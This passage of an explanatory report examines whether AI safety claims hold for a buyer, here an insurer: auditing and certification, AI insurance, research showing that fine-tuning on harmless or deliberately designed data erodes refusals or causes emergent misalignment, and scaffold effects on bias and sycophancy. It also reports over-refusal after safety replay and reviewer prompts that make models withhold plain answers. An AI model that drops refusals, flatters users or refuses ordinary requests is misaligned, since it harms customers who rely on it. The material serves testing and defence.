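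An insurer that launches its assistant in 2027 will do so before the first of these audits. The transparency reports that the Act requires with each new model may help sooner, since large developers must disclose in them how far outside evaluators took part. Other governments may follow Illinois. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee organisations that audit the labs, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

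### What the certificates cover

Certificates are more common than audits of this kind, and vendors cite them in their sales material. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor reads its policies and risk assessments, then uses interviews and records to check that staff follow them. The auditor looks for named responsibilities, impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two certified companies could sell models of very different quality.

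The buyer should read the scope on the certificate, because a company can certify only some of its activities. If the insurer buys contact-centre software, the certificate may cover only the software company's development process or only the lab's.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over its systems and data. Security is always in scope, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and as the company intended, and doesn't include a check on the model's answers. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For the insurer, the most useful part may be the list of controls the customer must operate itself, such as removing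 the accounts of employees who leave.

AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the insurer's question. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced this standard for AI agents in 2025 and links it to insurance. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers review policies, attack the agent with jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and check whether it invents facts. They repeat the technical tests at least every quarter while the certificate is valid.

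AIUC-1 therefore covers a vendor's product built around a model, including the product's own system prompt and tools. If the insurer subscribed to certified contact-centre software and changed little, the results would be better evidence than a system card, though they would not cover the insurer's policy wordings. If the insurer built its own assistant on the lab's API, somebody would have to test that assistant.

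| Check | What the checker examines | Evidence about the insurer's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 before release | The model's ability to do AI research | None |
| METR's review of the risk report | Whether Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk holds | None |
| Annual audit under SB 315 | Whether the lab follows its own safety framework | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI work | None |
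| SOC 2 report | Controls over systems and data | None about the quality of answers |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The policies and tested behaviour of one agent | Some, if the insurer uses that agent much as the testers did |

### How underwriters treat AI losses

The insurer in the example also buys liability cover for its own mistakes. The underwriter that sells this cover will pay if the assistant fails, so it has a reason to find out how good the assistant is. That makes insurance attractive to people who distrust both the lab and the buyer's project team.

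The underwriter starts from an expected loss. At a 1% error rate, the insurer's 4,000 coverage answers a month include 480 wrong ones over a year. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $10,000 on average, the expected loss is:

480 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $48,000 a year

The premium has to cover this sum, the underwriter's expenses and a margin for uncertainty. If the 1% error rate comes from three errors in 300 marked answers, the 95% confidence interval gives an expected loss of about $10,000 to $139,000. With 30 errors in 3,000 answers, the range would be about $32,000 to $68,000. An underwriter could offer a lower price with the larger sample, but nothing in the lab's system card would narrow the range.

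Underwriters also worry about many losses happening at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but if a thousand companies use the same model and an update makes it misread exclusions, all of them may have claims in the same week. An underwriter cannot deal with that risk simply by selling more policies, because the new customers probably use the same few models.

Some underwriters have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add optional AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The insurer deploying the assistant is most likely to face a purely financial loss, such as a family's repair bill after wrong advice, which would normally fall under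 professional liability. For professional liability policies, W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for claims that involve any actual or alleged use of AI. The insurer should check an old policy for such wording before assuming it covers the new assistant.

Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, "one way or the other". They also propose that labs selling to governments should have to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A lab that had to buy this insurance would face questions from an underwriter with money at stake.

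Other companies sell specialist cover. In 2025, Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy like this needs a baseline for the tool's performance, so someone has to test the tool before cover begins. That test is an independent check of the product, and it can include the buyer's own configuration.

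An ordinary insurance application involves much less checking. The underwriter may ask which model the company uses, whether employees review its answers and whether anything has gone wrong, but usually relies on what the applicant writes. If the applicant copies a harmless response rate of 99.53% from a system card, the underwriter has not verified the lab's claim, and the applicant has made a statement about its own product that it cannot support. A company can lose its cover if it makes a materially false statement on an application.

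### Whether the audits ask the buyer's question

Critics are largely right that, in 2026, most expert auditing concerns catastrophes, while the insurer wants to know about deductibles and distressed customers. But Brundage and colleagues propose that audits also cover errors that harm users, theft of user data, and social harms such as addiction and help with self-harm. An auditor with this scope could examine the self-harm conversations in which Fable 5.1 did badly without a system prompt, and check how the lab graded them.

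Even a catastrophic-risk audit has some indirect value to a buyer. If an auditor finds that a lab broke its own rules on dangerous capabilities, where public attention is greatest, the buyer should doubt the lab's less closely watched claims about bias or invented facts. A favorable audit is weaker evidence that those claims are true, because a lab may take more care over weapons risks than over customer service errors.

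In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that labs' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the science is too young for settled methods. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge for themselves. A buyer's claims are easier to make precise. The insurer can define a wrong answer about a deductible, count such answers and have an outsider check the count, which nobody can yet do for a model's hidden aims.

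### Who pays the auditor

Auditors also have reasons to please the companies they audit. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement if it disliked the results.

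METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate", which an evaluator that only wanted to keep its access probably would not have done. This partly answers the concern that evaluators who depend on labs for access will go easy on them. But a critical review doesn't solve the problems of evaluators' small size and lack of authority. METR cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring, even if it publishes its doubts.

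SB 315 requires large labs to be audited, but each lab still chooses and hires its auditor and may prefer a lenient one. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They also recommend a body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects accounting firms in the US, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could both gain from more auditing, although these proposals would also constrain auditors.

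The insurer can avoid part of the conflict of interest by hiring its own tester, who has no reason to please the lab, as long as the manager who promised the launch date doesn't award the contract.

### How long a finding lasts

Fable had three versions in 2026, and an annual audit would have covered at most one of them while it was new. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can outlast many models. Brundage and colleagues concede that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks".

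They would deal with this by attaching explicit conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor the live service for changes. No lab yet offers its customers all of this, but the insurer can keep similar records itself, noting beside each outside finding the model version, the date and the changes that would make the finding unusable. For example, the insurer would need to review AIUC-1 results for a vendor's agent after the same changes that call for a new test of the insurer's own system. It would also need to review them if the vendor fine-tuned the model, because the testers would have examined a different model from the one in service.

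## Whether safety claims survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can change any of the model's behaviours. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 old service conversations that contain nothing harmful. The insurer still needs to know which behaviours described in the system card the new model has kept. The new model may no longer refuse the same harmful requests, treat customers of different ages alike or admit when it does not know something.

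In most published experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes much less likely. The effect varies widely with the data, the training settings and the model, and at least one recent study found almost no effect. Nearly all the experiments used open-weight models far smaller than the labs' flagship models.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

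A lab first trains a model to predict text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, and no separate component holds the safety rules. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. For each example, the software shifts them slightly to make the answer in the insurer's records more likely. If no example contains a harmful request, nothing in this process penalises a shift that also makes refusals less likely.

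The insurer would not notice this from its training figures, because they can improve while the model's refusals weaken. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the figures a customer can monitor during a job, mainly prediction error and accuracy on the customer's own examples.

A company can also train a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Microsoft uses, a table of original weights *W* stays fixed and training adjusts two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*. The model then runs on:

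*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the width of the thin tables and *α* sets how strongly they affect *W*′. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and *r* is 8, the thin tables hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in *W*. This saves money, but the model uses *W*′ to produce its answers, so its behaviour can change even though *W* does not.

### Why safety training is fragile

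Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning makes models less safe. Many describe it as forgetting, because a network trained on a new task often gets worse at an old one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the training procedure itself causes the problem. They trained a small model on its own answers to a set of questions instead of answers written by people. Harmful behaviour rose far less than with the human-written answers, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from new content.

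However, a model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognize them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could make refusals collapse while general ability declined only mildly. A few safety examples then restored the refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents which requests are harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the pathway from that representation to a refusal.

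Others point to the training examples, since some harmless ones may change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how training moved the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmless data moved them steadily toward a less safe version of the model. In one run, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first and then dropped below 1, so a test halfway through could have been falsely reassuring.

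They then scored individual training examples by this effect and trained separate models on sets of 1,000, all from the same harmless collection. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71% of harmful test requests after training on the riskiest set, compared with 3% after training on the least risky set. This is strong evidence that the choice of examples matters, although the researchers deliberately used a training setting that would produce more damage.

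Another explanation is that safety training is shallow. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) cites research showing that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Refusals usually begin in those words, but the answers in a company's service records usually start by helping. Training on those records could therefore change the words that a refusal depends on.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. If forgetting is the main problem, the insurer should keep safety examples in the training data. If certain examples cause most of the damage, the insurer should look for them before training.

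### How large the effect is

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before. The effect appeared in a commercial model as well as an open-weight one, but both models are now several generations old.

Fraser and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment to test how stable the results were. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two collections after removing safety-related questions. They saved 150 versions and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and data, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled.

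The size of the increase depended partly on chance. With the same model, data and settings, the share of harmful answers could be 73% or 82%, a difference of about 40 answers on 440 requests. The difference came from the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. One version refused a request to insult Asian students in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. The insurer therefore has to run several tests on the exact version it will use, and repeat them whenever it retrains the model, even on the same data.

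The same Canadian group later questioned how researchers measure the damage, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety tests incoherently, and that automated graders were unreliable on such answers. Conclusions about the damage could also change with the benchmark or the grader. They also argue that experiments should train a model toward a specific skill, because otherwise the amount of training is arbitrary. A company would normally stop once the model did its job, so an experiment that trains for longer may overstate the company's risk.

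*Safety Offset Learning*, an October 2026 study by Wang, Hu and colleagues, is the best evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can be fairly safe. Wang and Hu's team trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on one benchmark, which is close to a clear refusal every time, and between 1.08 and 1.69 on two others. The study also shows that someone can design harmless-looking data to weaken refusals, so a training set that passes a filter for harmful content may still be unsafe.

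Both 2026 teams trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on versions of Alpaca, and differences in procedure may explain much of the contrast in their results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues went through each set of 1,000 examples ten times, or about 1,250 weight updates. Wang, Hu and colleagues reported their main results after 300 updates. The teams also used different test requests and graders. An insurer that trains briefly on clean data may therefore see little damage, but it can't count on that.

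### Models adapted to medicine

Medical models are closer to the insurer's plan, because their developers adapted them to a professional field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with medical versions of it on high-risk medical requests. The original gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a version named UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical version. The subject of the training data therefore does not alone determine how much safety a model loses, and the paper suggests that the training objective also matters.

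Even UltraMedical's safety results depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examines models that give instructions to a care robot. In its tests, UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. A company that chose a specialised model based on one safety benchmark could easily have reached the opposite conclusion with another.

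An overall score can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes a model makes. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medical models with general ones and finds no change in total risk. Two of the medical models reduced some concrete dangers but became more overconfident. When a patient asked whether a gel should have cured her bacterial infection, the general Mistral model hedged and recommended an examination. Its medical counterpart, BioMistral, twice made a firm statement about genital warts instead. The insurer should watch for the same change, since a customer is more likely to act on a confident wrong answer about flood cover than on a hesitant one.

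Bias results may not hold after fine-tuning either. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically trained version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure and had larger demographic biases. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is enough reason for the insurer to repeat any bias test after fine-tuning.

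### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas a model with emergent misalignment can also give harmful answers to harmless questions.

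In November 2026, researchers still disagreed about why fine-tuning can make a model behave badly. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a badly behaved character, which fine-tuning strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view. Other researchers think the model picks up the intent implied by the training data, or that the training process is the cause.

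How often the effect occurs is also uncertain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of the 12 open-weight models tested showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally had more severe misalignment. Other researchers have produced the effect in models of many sizes, so part of the disagreement may be about how consistently it must appear to count.

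These experiments mostly use data with a narrow fault, such as insecure code. Most service conversations have no such fault, but an insurer's records could include years of conversations in which staff misled customers about what they could claim. A few such conversations would not necessarily make a model broadly misaligned, but the insurer has good reason to remove them because the model would learn to repeat the bad advice.

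Companies may eventually be able to find likely problems before fine-tuning a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. If the method also works for ordinary business data, a company could use it to decide which questions to test most heavily.

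### Methods that preserve safety

Much of the damage is preventable, at least in small models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it to solve school maths problems, classify film reviews or write code. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards, averaged over three test sets, and the model's score on its new task.

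| Training method | Maths: harmful requests that succeeded | Maths: problems solved | Reviews: harmful requests that succeeded | Reviews: accuracy | Code: harmful requests that succeeded | Code: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay of safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Limits on changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

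The replay method stores some harmful requests with the safe model's outputs for them, and penalises the new model when it departs from those outputs. For maths, 250 stored examples were enough alongside 5,000 problems, and the model solved only about 14 fewer problems out of 500. Limiting changes to important weights worked much less well and more than halved the model's coding score.

Replay can also make a model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues measured this only in runs where a tenth of the maths training data was harmful. The model refused 14.4% of safe requests that superficially resembled harmful ones after replay, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Such an assistant might turn away a customer who asks whether the policy covers drug treatment. Another method, which keeps the model's internal activity close to the original's, lowered wrong refusals to 3.0% and was about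 as good as replay at stopping harmful answers.

The replay results come from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers' safety training used only 10,000 examples, far fewer than the millions that labs may use. An insurer would also need control over the training calculation, which a hosted service may not allow. The insurer could more easily mix safety examples into its training file. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding safety examples equal to up to 5% of the task data was enough, while larger shares could make a model refuse requests it should answer.

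Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate can also reduce misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. For models available only through an API, a lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Microsoft lets customers deploy any of the three most recent saved versions from a finished job, so a customer could test an earlier version and choose it if it is safer.

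Guo and colleagues found that LoRA, a gentler form of training, reduced the early collapse of refusals but protected less as the amount of training grew. For emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes research in which three remedies reduced bad behaviour, but some of it still appeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones. A company that applies a remedy and then runs only a standard safety test could therefore miss the remaining bad behaviour.

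A company that has already fine-tuned a model can also try to correct its behaviour while it runs. Gan and colleagues used a well-aligned general model to steer the internal activity of specialised models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. This improved safety results by up to 22.2% while preserving the models' specialised skills. An older technique, in which the general model influences the choice of words, did much worse. In one pairing it cut a maths model's accuracy from 79.0% to 27.7%, often because the model gave the right answer and then kept writing. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so it suits open-weight models that the company runs itself.

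### Which models a customer can fine-tune

Companies may not be able to fine-tune the newest flagship models, in which case the question doesn't arise. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, although Anthropic had already released Fable 5. In 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. An insurer that wants to use Fable 5.2 will therefore probably have to shape the model's behaviour through the system prompt.

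OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI shuts down the underlying models. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of some of the same models through its own cloud. In May 2026 these included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 available only to selected customers. Microsoft plans to retire deployments of fine-tuned GPT-4o on March 31, 2027, so a company that starts fine-tuning GPT-4o there now would soon have to move to another model and repeat its tests.

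Google's fine-tuning service seems to cover newer models. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a June news summary, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series. Google has since released Gemini 4, so a buyer should check the current list.

The research on small models is therefore relevant to buyers. Several of these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which AWS lets customers fine-tune. If the insurer fine-tunes a model, it will probably choose one like this or an older commercial one. The evidence is much weaker for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but few customers can fine-tune those.

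### What the vendors check

Vendors differ in how much they check fine-tuned models. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft screens the training data for harmful content, then simulates conversations with the new model to look for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Google's service offers an evaluation after training, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* marks it as optional, and its example measures fluency, which a model may keep even if it has lost some of its refusals.

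There is some evidence that a vendor's protections work. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the same harmless collections, the model became less harmful. The fine-tuning job's log recorded a safety evaluation. OpenAI was also monitoring use, and during the tests it flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of some test requests. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had protected the model during training or filtered its answers afterwards. If OpenAI used a filter, the insurer would not get that protection with an open-weight model it ran itself.

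Even with these checks, a system card describes only the model that the lab released. The lab cannot have tested a version that a customer later trains on private data. If a customer could fine-tune Fable 5.1, the harmless response rates in its card would not apply to the fine-tuned model. The insurer could still use the card to choose its tests, and would ideally run them before and after training with the same requests and grader.

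A vendor's check is also narrower than the insurer's. Microsoft's screening covers categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, but it cannot show whether the model now promises payouts too readily, because Microsoft does not know the insurer's policies. US banking guidance similarly leaves the bank to evaluate its own customisations.

### When a modified model brings new legal duties

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the "provider" of the modified model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification, for example documenting the new training data.

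An ordinary business project will use far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose the insurer trains Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 conversations of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each and goes through them three times, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, and computing power rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The insurer would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third, over 600,000 times as many as it plans to use.

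If the company does not know how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure, which is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable. The insurer's project would use around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, far below both figures.

A model can lose much of its safety training long before the company fine-tuning it reaches the legal threshold for taking on duties as a model provider, so staying below that threshold doesn't show that the model is still safe. Guo and colleagues found that refusals collapsed after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and Google Cloud recommends that customers supply at least 100 to 500. Separate rules for high-risk systems can apply even if nobody has modified the model.

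### What would settle the question for frontier models

The existing evidence does not show whether larger models are more robust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained larger Qwen3 models on sets of harmless examples that they had ranked by risk. After training on the riskiest set, harmful requests succeeded 71% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model, 55% with the 14-billion-parameter model and 29% with the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may resist the damage better, or the ranking may have suited them less well because the researchers made it using the 8-billion-parameter model. By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment affected the largest models most.

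Customers cannot fine-tune most flagship models, so the labs themselves would have to run the experiment that would settle whether their safety claims survive fine-tuning. A lab could train its current flagship on several ordinary business datasets, such as insurance conversations, legal summaries and shop enquiries. It would stop each run when performance on the task levelled off, as a sensible customer would, and repeat the run with at least five random seeds. It would run the safety tests from its system card before and after training, with production safeguards on and off, and publish the safety scores beside the task scores.

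A lab could afford this. It would need about 4,000 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.47% to 1%. The margin of error in Anthropic's September card implies that Anthropic already used several times as many for a single score. The tests should also include long conversations, bias and wrong refusals, because a model could keep refusing obviously harmful requests while getting worse in these areas. If the lab published the results by dataset, an insurer could see which behaviours had changed after training on data like its own, and test those first.

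## Whether safety claims survive agents, retrieval and new settings

Most companies that buy a flagship model never change its weights. The insurer would use Fable 5.2 as Anthropic supplies it and add a scaffold that works through a request in several steps, a search of its policy documents, tools that open customer records, and later a Spanish version. Each addition changes what the model reads before it answers, so each can change how the model behaves.

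Outside researchers can use an API to study how scaffolds, retrieval and tools affect the safety of flagship models, but they mostly can't study the effects of fine-tuning on those models. Their results suggest that a scaffold may barely change a model's average safety score while making one behaviour much worse. Retrieved documents and tools also add risks that tests of the model alone do not cover.

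### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored answers and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

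The questions came from four benchmarks. One is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic also uses. Another, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. A third mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, to test whether a model refuses only the harmful ones. The last measures sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, by having a user describe their views and then ask the model for an opinion. A "safe" answer therefore means something different on each benchmark, so the combined score is only a rough measure.

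| Set-up | How it handles a question | Safe answers | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The model answers in one call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons, uses a simple tool, reads the result and repeats, up to five times | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
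| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 2 points in either direction as practically zero. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds both stayed within that margin. Map-reduce, a common pattern in business software, produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

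### Why splitting the question lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold mostly dropped the answer options before the questions reached the workers, the separate model calls that each handle part of a task. For example, one bias question asks which of two book-club organisers was forgetful, and the correct option is "unknown". The first call splits this into smaller questions, and a worker might receive only "Which organiser was forgetful?" Without the "unknown" option, the worker treats the question as open-ended and may name a person. The last call receives the original question with its options, but it works from the workers' answers.

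To check this, Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step (some questions had none). They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely in a direct call and 157 through map-reduce, and it answered 186 safely with the options restored. DeepSeek fell from 162 to 101, then rose to 141. GPT-5.2 recovered less than half of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Lost options probably explain much of the drop in safe answers for some models but not for all. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. Asking the models to reason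 at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so long reasoning was not the cause.

Careful design may avoid most of this loss. In a small trial on 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold. It fell 4 points with a version that let each worker see the whole question, built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents.

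A scaffold can also lose details from messages sent by the insurer's customers, even though these are not multiple-choice questions. A woman might write that her husband died on Sunday and ask whether his policy pays for the funeral. If a worker receives only "Does this policy cover funeral costs?", its answer will not take his death into account. Gringras recommends checking what share of the safety-critical instructions reaches the last calls in the chain. The insurer can do this easily, because its developers can log every call and search the logs for the sentences it relies on.

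### A small average and large individual changes

The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter to a buyer, because an average hides changes that go in opposite directions, and some of those in the sycophancy results were very large. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. Gringras left out Gemini because a different version of it had answered those questions.

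| Model | Direct API | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average for all five models barely changed, but the changes for Opus and Llama 4 differed by 35.6 points. One possible reason is that Opus included the user's views or values in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Answers were more sycophantic when this happened, but Gringras looked for the pattern after the fact and did not show that it was the cause.

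The multi-agent scaffold also improved accuracy on one kind of bias question and reduced it on another. The share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose text gave no clue, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose text contained the answer. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions can lower accuracy by itself. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the instructions told the model to look for bias. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points, while the most insistent ones lowered it for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

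An insurer could easily cause the same problem by adding a second model to catch unsupported promises of payment. The assistant may then tell customers it can't say whether their policy covers a burst pipe, even when the policy plainly does. The insurer would see fewer false promises but might not notice the useless answers unless it counted them too.

The models' scores also depended on whether questions came with answer options. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions both with options and without. Without options, the models resisted the user's opinion 53.3% of the time instead of 33.7%, and their bias score rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, but their score on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus without them.

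These gaps may come partly from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the free-text ones. Either way, a multiple-choice score in a system card describes a task that the insurer's customers will never set. The insurer should also be careful with simple graders. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords, four of the study's five exploratory findings would have been spurious, exaggerated or reversed.

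### Why one safety score should not decide a launch

A risk committee would like a single number with a pass mark. To test whether the four benchmarks could provide one, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. Roughly, a value near 1 would mean that the combined score measured something stable, and a value near 0 that it mostly reflected the choice of benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

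That interval runs from useless to very good. A combined score may still have value, but a company that based its launch decision on one would not know whether it measured anything. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's combined score rose by 0.9 points, so a committee that looked only at that number would have approved the change. But the share of unsafe requests the model refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, which means it failed to refuse 21 of 125 requests instead of 7. The insurer would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of failure it cares about.

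Gringras's study uses benchmarks that are proxies, and a model that resists a stranger's political opinions may still give a policyholder bad advice. The study did not cover dangerous capabilities or deliberate deception. All six models are from February 2026, and at least the Claude and GPT models have newer versions. The scaffolds were simple and had no outside search, so the near-zero result for ReAct may not hold for an agent that reads company documents.

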